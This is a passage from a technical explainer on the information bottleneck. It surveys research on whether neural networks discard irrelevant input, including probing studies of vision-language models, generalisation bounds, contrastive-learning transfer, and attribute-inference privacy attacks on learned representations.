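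This experiment tests something different from the theorem. The theorem concerns an N that varies in the training distribution without affecting the label. If tense never varies, even an exact bottleneck would gain nothing by treating the two tenses alike, as with the cow on sand that never occurs in training. (In practice the selection was imperfect. The automatic method for labelling tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels 89% of the time.)

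Ravichander and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the property did vary at random. The "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. In a randomly chosen half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter. The c was unrelated to the answer and to the first letters, which are the only information the task requires.

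The network solved the task perfectly, but a probe could still tell whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. The representation therefore held at least 0.54 bits about whether a c was present. This is the clearest example here of a network trained without a compression penalty that fully learned its task and still kept an independent nuisance.

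Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but probes found less information about N in smaller networks. A narrow layer can therefore lead a network to drop N even without a penalty, but, like the cap on codewords, it doesn't force this if there is spare capacity.

They then tried to remove the c deliberately. While the network learned the task, they trained a second network, the adversary, to detect the c, and trained the first network to make it fail. At every strength of adversarial training they tried, the adversary's final accuracy was below 51.2%, which is what always giving the more common answer would achieve. But a new probe trained on the finished representation was right between 94.5% and 100% of the time, so the training had defeated the adversary without removing the information.

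### Irrelevant objects in vision-language models

Large models that take both images and text are a harder test of whether networks discard irrelevant input. *What do your logits know?* examined three of them by asking for a one-word answer to whether an image contained a certain object. Most of the image is irrelevant to that question.

The main experiment used computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's state just before it produced its first word. One group of probes received the hidden state of a single layer. Another received only some of the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next words or word fragments. The top two logits belonged to "yes" and "no".

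The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the object was present. The error is the average difference between the true and the predicted number of other objects. L is the number of layers, which ranged from 33 to 41 across the three models.

| Input to the probe | Error in the number of other objects | Accuracy on the target's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.00 | 12% |
| Top 2 logits | 1.78 | 14% |
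| Top L logits | 1.51 | 84% |
| Top 2L logits | 1.27 | 85% |
| Top 5L logits | 0.99 | 85% |
| Top 15L logits | 0.84 | 85% |
| Best hidden layer | 0.60 | 85% |

The hidden state gave a fairly accurate count of objects that the question didn't mention. The logits for "yes" and "no" did little better than the baseline, while about 500 to 600 logits recovered most of the best hidden layer's accuracy. The other two models, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, both had an error of 1.78 with two logits. With their best hidden layers, the error was 0.66 for LLaVA-7B and 0.73 for Llama-3.2-11B.

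More logits reveal more about the final hidden state because each is a different projection of it. The target's colour could be recovered from about as many logits as the model has layers, while recovering the number of other objects took far more. So the highest logits mainly, but not exclusively, reflected the target.

The remaining signal in the top two logits isn't necessarily a failure to discard. A crowded scene may make the model less sure of its answer, and a representation of the answer's probability would then have to reflect the crowding. The wording of the questions could also hint at how crowded the scene is, because the researchers described each target with as few words as would identify it, and a scene with more objects tends to need a longer description. But the wording is unlikely to account for an error as low as 0.60.

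Photographs gave similar results. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's best hidden layer predicted whether a person was in the picture with 94% accuracy. A probe on two logits scored 50%, which is chance, and one on 13L logits scored 92%. People are more common around some objects than others, so part of this accuracy may come from the object named in the question.

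None of this contradicts the theorem, and the missing penalty is only one reason. The yes-or-no answer is the label in the experiment, but the models were trained to answer many kinds of question about an image, including how many objects it shows. The other objects are relevant to that broader task, so the first premise fails as well. The paper also notes that it is unclear what the target of a bottleneck would be for a general-purpose model, and that the models' architecture tends to preserve information because each layer adds its result to the previous state instead of replacing it.

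The probes also don't show that the models used the number of other objects to answer. Showing this would require changing the other objects, or the corresponding part of the hidden state, and checking whether the answer changes.

### How much each layer preserves of its own input

In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues published a study of nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct these patches from the layer's output, and measured R², the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered.

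In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1.0 in the first layer whose filters cover more than a single position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. The exceptions were MobileNetV2, which ended at 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0, which ended at 0.79.

These figures measure how well the decoder reconstructed each layer's own input, not how much of the original photograph survives. A background that disappeared in an earlier layer is no longer part of that input. R² also doesn't separate signal from nuisance, so a value of 0.3 could reflect the loss of either. Neighbouring patches overlap, so information missing from one output may still be available from the next.

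Much of the decline comes from the architecture. The best predictor of R² was the number of directions needed to describe 98% of the variance in a layer's patches, divided by the number of output channels. When this ratio is high, the layer has too few channels to preserve all those directions, whatever its weights are.

To separate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and gave that layer the same patches. They also added four networks trained on smaller datasets, bringing the total to 13. Training often made layers somewhat more selective. Averaged over layers, trained weights preserved less than random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, but most differences were small. They ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

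The R² values are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. The comparison with random weights is more reliable, because its direction stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when the largest decoder replaced the linear one.

Recoverability can be high even after heavy compression. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For ResNet18, the values were 0.93 and 0.49. The average gap between the two datasets was almost the same with random weights, so Spiridonov and colleagues attribute the gap to the inputs that reach each layer. A network separating only ten classes may remove more of the variation in earlier layers, leaving the last layer with simpler patches that are easier to reconstruct.

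## When keeping or dropping the component makes a difference

A network that keeps an irrelevant background in Z can predict exactly as well as one that drops it, as long as nothing after Z uses the background. Whether Z contains the background still matters for privacy and for later tasks that reuse Z.

### Dropped, unused and used

Let s be the brightness of a shape and n the brightness of its background, and let the label equal s. One network has the representation Z = s, so it has dropped n. Another has Z = (s,n) and outputs s, so it keeps n without using it. A third also has Z = (s,n) but outputs s + 0.1n.

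The first two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. If a prediction g(S) depends only on S, its expected loss is

Σ p(s,y) × loss(g(s), y),

where the sum runs over all combinations of s and y. N does not appear in this formula. As long as S and its relation to the label stay the same, the backgrounds can become brighter, take on patterns that never occurred in training or even become correlated with the label, and the expected loss won't change. In the four-bit picture, naming the shape is right 90% of the time on any background. A change in the annotator is another matter. If the annotator's error rate rises to 20%, accuracy falls to 80%, even for a network that dropped the background.

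The third network has a squared error of 0.01n². If n has mean zero, the average error is 0.01 times its variance, so it grows when the backgrounds become more varied. (A shortcut is worse, because the network gains from using it in training and then loses when its relation to the label changes.)

A network's output can also be unaffected by N on the training data but depend on it on new data. Suppose two rectified linear units compute max(0, s + n + 5) and max(0, s − n + 5), and the output is their average minus 5. If s stays between −1 and 1 and n between −3 and 3, both units are positive, n cancels and the output is s. But at s = 0 and n = 10, the units give 15 and 0, so the output is 2.5 instead of 0. The guarantee above therefore requires the predictions to depend only on S for the new values of N as well, which is always true when Z = s.

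### What irrelevant inputs cost in a regression

Linear regression shows how much harm comes from using irrelevant inputs by accident. In this example, the label is an unknown multiple of one relevant input plus noise with variance 1, and there are 50 irrelevant inputs. All 51 inputs are independent standard normal variables. A learner fits their coefficients to 200 examples by least squares, without an intercept.

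The correct coefficient of each irrelevant input is zero, but the noise in the labels makes the estimates differ from zero. For normal inputs, the variance of each estimated coefficient is

1/(200 − 51 − 1) = 1/148.

On a new example, an irrelevant input with variance 1 adds its squared coefficient, which averages 1/148, to the expected squared error. All 50 together add 50/148 ≈ 0.34, bringing the total expected error to 1.34, compared with 1.005 for a regression on the relevant input alone. The training error is lower with all the inputs, averaging 0.745 compared with 0.995 for only the relevant one, because the extra coefficients fit some of the noise.

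If the variance of the irrelevant inputs rises ninefold at test time, they add 9 × 50/148 ≈ 3.04, even though S and its relation to the label haven't changed. If these inputs are all zero at test time, they add nothing.

More data reduces the harm in both settings. With 2,000 examples, the irrelevant inputs add 0.026 on the original distribution and 0.23 after the ninefold rise. With 20,000, they add 0.0025 and 0.023. With unlimited data, their coefficients are zero, so the learner keeps the irrelevant inputs but doesn't use them.

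The same calculation applies when someone freezes a representation and fits a new output layer to a few labeled examples. If Z contains the 50 irrelevant inputs, the new layer will use them a little, even if the original output layer did not. Dropping N from Z prevents this.

Dubois and colleagues consider a label that is a function of the input and a representation Z that is both sufficient and minimal with respect to a chosen family of classifiers. They prove that every classifier in the family that fits the training set as well as possible also reaches the best achievable test loss. They illustrate this with a network that has to sort 200 handwritten digits into odd and even. On an ordinary network's representation, they can train a classifier that does well on the training digits but badly on new ones. With their own training method, the family contains no such classifier.

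Federici and colleagues found a similar benefit when labels were scarce. They trained encoders on pairs of slightly distorted digit images without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to each frozen representation. Representations that held less information about the image tended to do better with few labels. The representation that kept almost nothing beyond the digit lost hardly any accuracy even with one labelled example per digit.

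### Bounds based on superfluous information

The regression result depends on normally distributed inputs and least squares. For neural networks, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved bounds on the generalisation gap in terms of the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y). The gap is the expected loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training set.

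For an encoder chosen independently of the n training examples, the gap is, with high probability, at most about

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n],

up to constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier conjecture had 2 to the power I(X;Z) in place of the information term. In the four-bit picture, I(X;Z|Y) is 0.469 bits for the shape alone and 3.469 bits for the whole picture. If the omitted factors were equal, the whole picture would need about three times as many examples for the same bound.

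This result does not cover an encoder learned from the same examples, which can memorise the training labels in a list and still store only one bit in Z. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a second quantity for learned encoders, the information that the encoder holds about the training set:

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training set) + 1)/n].

For 1,000 random binary labels, the list holds at least 1,000 bits. The expression is then at least 1, so it does not rule out failure on every new picture.

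The proofs assume a bounded loss and finite sets of possible inputs and encoders, as on any digital computer. For continuous inputs, Kawaguchi and colleagues sort the activations into bins and add a term for the resulting change in loss. Wider bins lower the measured information but can raise this term, so choosing wide bins can't make the bound arbitrarily small.

The theorems also assume that new examples come from the training distribution. They say nothing about the error after the ninefold rise in variance.

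Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the gap in loss with estimates of superfluous information and information in the weights. The correlation was 0.71 for superfluous information alone, 0.29 for information in the weights alone and 0.85 for the two combined. The 0.71 and 0.85 figures use the layer with the smallest value, as the theorem allows. When they averaged the superfluous information over layers instead, its correlation was only 0.21. The networks also differed in architecture, batch size and weight decay, so the correlations don't establish that removing superfluous information caused the smaller gaps.

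Some networks generalise well without compressing. Dubois and colleagues point to invertible networks, in which the input can be recovered exactly from the representation Z. Z therefore keeps the entire background, and its superfluous information is H(X|Y), which may be thousands of bits for photographs. With 10,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the first expression above is already 0.45 before the constants. The actual gap can be much smaller, because the bound only limits how large it can be.

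This is consistent with the theorems. Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling superfluous information is one way to control the generalization gap, but not a necessary one. Their theorem also allows a bound at the output layer that uses only the information in the weights, and that information can be small for an invertible network. Similarly, with enough data, the regression keeps 50 irrelevant inputs with almost no increase in error.

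### When N becomes the label of a later task

Dropping N has a cost if someone later wants to predict it. For a new label T, the information lost by using Z in place of the input is

I(X;T) − I(Z;T) = I(X;T|Z).

In the four-bit picture, let Z be the shape and T the background. Keeping only Z loses all three bits of information about T. Someone who sees the picture can always name the background, while someone who sees only Z guesses correctly one time in eight. More labelled examples of Z can't help, because Z contains no information about the background.

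Federici and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for deterministic encoders. If Z discards any information about a discrete input, there is some label that the input helps to predict and Z does not. They state the result for random encoders too, but there it can fail. For instance, if the input is one bit and Z copies it with 10% random errors, Z loses information but still helps to predict any label that depends on the bit.

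Losing information matters when a later task depends on it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied this loss in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, V₁ and V₂, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give both a similar representation. Each version serves as the label for the other. A minimal sufficient representation Z keeps only what the two versions share. Wang and colleagues prove that Z contains exactly I(V₁;T|V₂) fewer bits of information about a later task T than V₁ does. If the random colour changes remove most of the colour information the versions share, the representation will do worse on a task that depends on colour.

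They then added a training term that pushes the representations of different images apart, which should raise I(Z;X). The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of linear classifiers on frozen networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from ordinary supervised training, with and without the same term.

| Test | Contrastive | Contrastive, extra term | Supervised | Supervised, extra term |
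|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Textures | 29.5 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| Bird species | 8.9 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Flowers | 42.8 | 54.1 | 46.1 | 53.2 |
| Traffic signs | 92.4 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 94.5 |

The term made almost no difference on the original dataset but helped on all four new ones, most of all on flowers. Longer contrastive training without the term lowered the average accuracy on new datasets, as we would expect if the encoder gradually discarded more. But Wang and colleagues did not measure I(Z;X) directly, so the term could have helped in some other way. Giving the term a very large weight reduced accuracy again, which they attribute to noise entering the representation.

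Federici and colleagues, in contrast, found that discarding more helped. This depends on which information is relevant to the later label. Slightly distorting a digit doesn't change which digit it is, so an encoder can discard everything the two distorted versions don't share without losing information about the label. In another experiment, Federici and colleagues paired photographs with users' tags. Stronger compression greatly improved accuracy when there were few labels but slightly reduced it when all the labels were used. The tags probably left out some relevant details of the photographs, and losing those details mattered only when there were enough labels to learn from them.

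Redundant components that predict the original label can also be worth keeping. Xie and Li (2024), in *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, first train a network with a bottleneck and find the 5% of words or image patches that it relies on most. They then train an additional set of features, penalizing information that would disappear if those words or patches were masked. The network predicts from both sets.

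Trained on 50 labelled film reviews, a standard language model classified 66.6% of new reviews correctly, the same model with a bottleneck 68.9%, and their method 75.5%. With 1,000 reviews, the figures were 88.7%, 88.8% and 89.4%. They also trained the models on restaurant and business reviews, then fitted a new output layer for film reviews from another dataset. In this test, the standard model scored 86.5%, the bottleneck model 83.9% and their method 88.2%.

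The supplementary features help to predict the label, as the ground under the cows and camels does, so they are not independent nuisances. Xie and Li also kept a weak compression penalty in their method. Without it, accuracy with 50 film reviews fell from 75.5% to 71.3%, so retaining extra relevant features worked better when combined with compressing the rest, at least for text.

### Models without a single label

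*What do your logits know?* notes that the developers of a general-purpose model don't necessarily know all its later tasks in advance. For example, the background is irrelevant to the question "Is it a circle?", but a model needs it to answer "What is behind it?"

A bottleneck can treat the answers to all possible questions as one combined label. N is then conditionally irrelevant only if it adds no information about any answer beyond what S provides. If users may ask about any of the picture's four bits, a representation sufficient for every question must store all four.

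How much the optimum keeps now depends on how often users ask each question. Suppose users ask about one particular bit with probability q, and the encoder stores the picture before it receives the question. If the four bits are independent, storing this one lowers the average uncertainty about the answer by q bits and adds a penalty of β. The optimum therefore keeps the bit if q is above β and drops it if q is below. At β = 0.01, it drops any bit that users ask about less than 1% of the time, even though such a bit isn't irrelevant in any of the senses defined earlier.

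An encoder that receives the question along with the picture can do better, because it needs to store only the one-bit answer. But that answer doesn't help with a follow-up question about another part of the picture. For that, the model needs to keep the original picture or a fuller representation of it.

### Privacy and overlearning

Information that helps with an unforeseen task can also help an attacker. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) consider services that compute Z from a photograph on a user's phone and send only Z to a server. They trained networks for simple tasks and then tried to predict sensitive attributes from the last hidden layer, using labelled examples that an attacker might have. They call it overlearning when a network learns to recognise attributes that its task doesn't require.

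They also tested a defence that adds two penalties to training, one on I(Z;X), as in the bottleneck, and one on the mutual information between Z and the sensitive attribute. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Guessing" means always predicting the most common value.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Guessing the attribute | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Task accuracy, without and with defence |
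|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face; race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 90.4, 88.2 |
| Gender from a face; which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 | 10.6 | 98.8, 97.7 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene; which of 365 scene types | 1.4 | 31.0 | 2.3 | 91.4, 89.8 |
| Mortality risk from medical records; age group | 16.0 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 84.3, 82.6 |

Some of these attributes are related to the label. A person's identity determines the gender label, for instance, so even a Z that held only the gender would reveal a little about identity. An attacker who knew only the gender could guess the most common man or the most common woman, and would be right at most 2 × 1.4% = 2.8% of the time. An attacker using the network's last hidden layer was right 33.7% of the time.

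Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and the attack still identified race in a racially mixed test set with 61% to 62% accuracy. A defence that penalises information about race could not have worked on that training set, because race did not vary in it.

The defence reduced the leak in every row and lowered task accuracy by one to two points. For the scenes, the attacker could then learn about as much as the indoor-or-outdoor label itself would reveal. The defence failed on a harder task, recognising 2,000 people in photo albums. Task accuracy fell from 77.3% to 29.6%, and the attacker could still often tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. A stronger attack, which first learned to convert the defended representation into a more revealing form, raised the attacker's accuracy on identity from 10.6% to 16.4%.

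Song and Shmatikov also fine-tuned the trained networks to predict the sensitive attribute directly. With 4% as much data as the original training set, a network first trained on gender identified people 15 points more accurately than one trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues wanted to improve this same kind of transfer.

"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" suggests that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks, because there may be no set of features that lets a network determine gender without also revealing race or identity. This can't be strictly true of the final output, since the predicted gender is itself a representation and reveals no more than gender does. The difficulty is in the intermediate layers, which need enough information to compute the answer. A service can avoid much of the leak by having the user's phone send only the answer, but the phone then has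 to do all the computation.

Even an output can reveal more than the answer if it includes scores for other words. Many commercial services show the 20 highest scores for the next word. *What do your logits know?* simulated an attacker who saw only these scores, produced in response to a question that didn't concern people. Depending on the model, the attacker could tell whether a person was in the photograph 58% to 62% of the time, a weak signal for one query given that chance was 50%. In tests on the computer-generated scenes, about 100 queries were enough to train an attack that beat chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

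Dropping a component can't hide an attribute that the label reveals, since any sufficient Z holds at least I(N;Y) bits about it. An attacker may also know part of the input. In the lamp example, someone who knows the first switch's position can work out the second's from Z. Hiding N from that person requires I(Z;N|S) to be zero, which a sufficient Z can achieve only if N is conditionally irrelevant.

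For an N that is an independent nuisance for the original label, the effect of excluding it from Z depends on the aim:

| Aim | Effect of excluding N | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same distribution | Helps or neutral | Helps when data are limited and the predictor would fit N by accident |
| Robustness to a change in N | Helps or neutral | Neutral if the predictions would ignore the new values of N anyway |
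| Transfer to a later task | Hurts or helps | Hurts if the new label depends on N; can help if it doesn't and labels are few |
| Privacy | Helps or neutral | Helps if N is sensitive and the attacker sees only Z |
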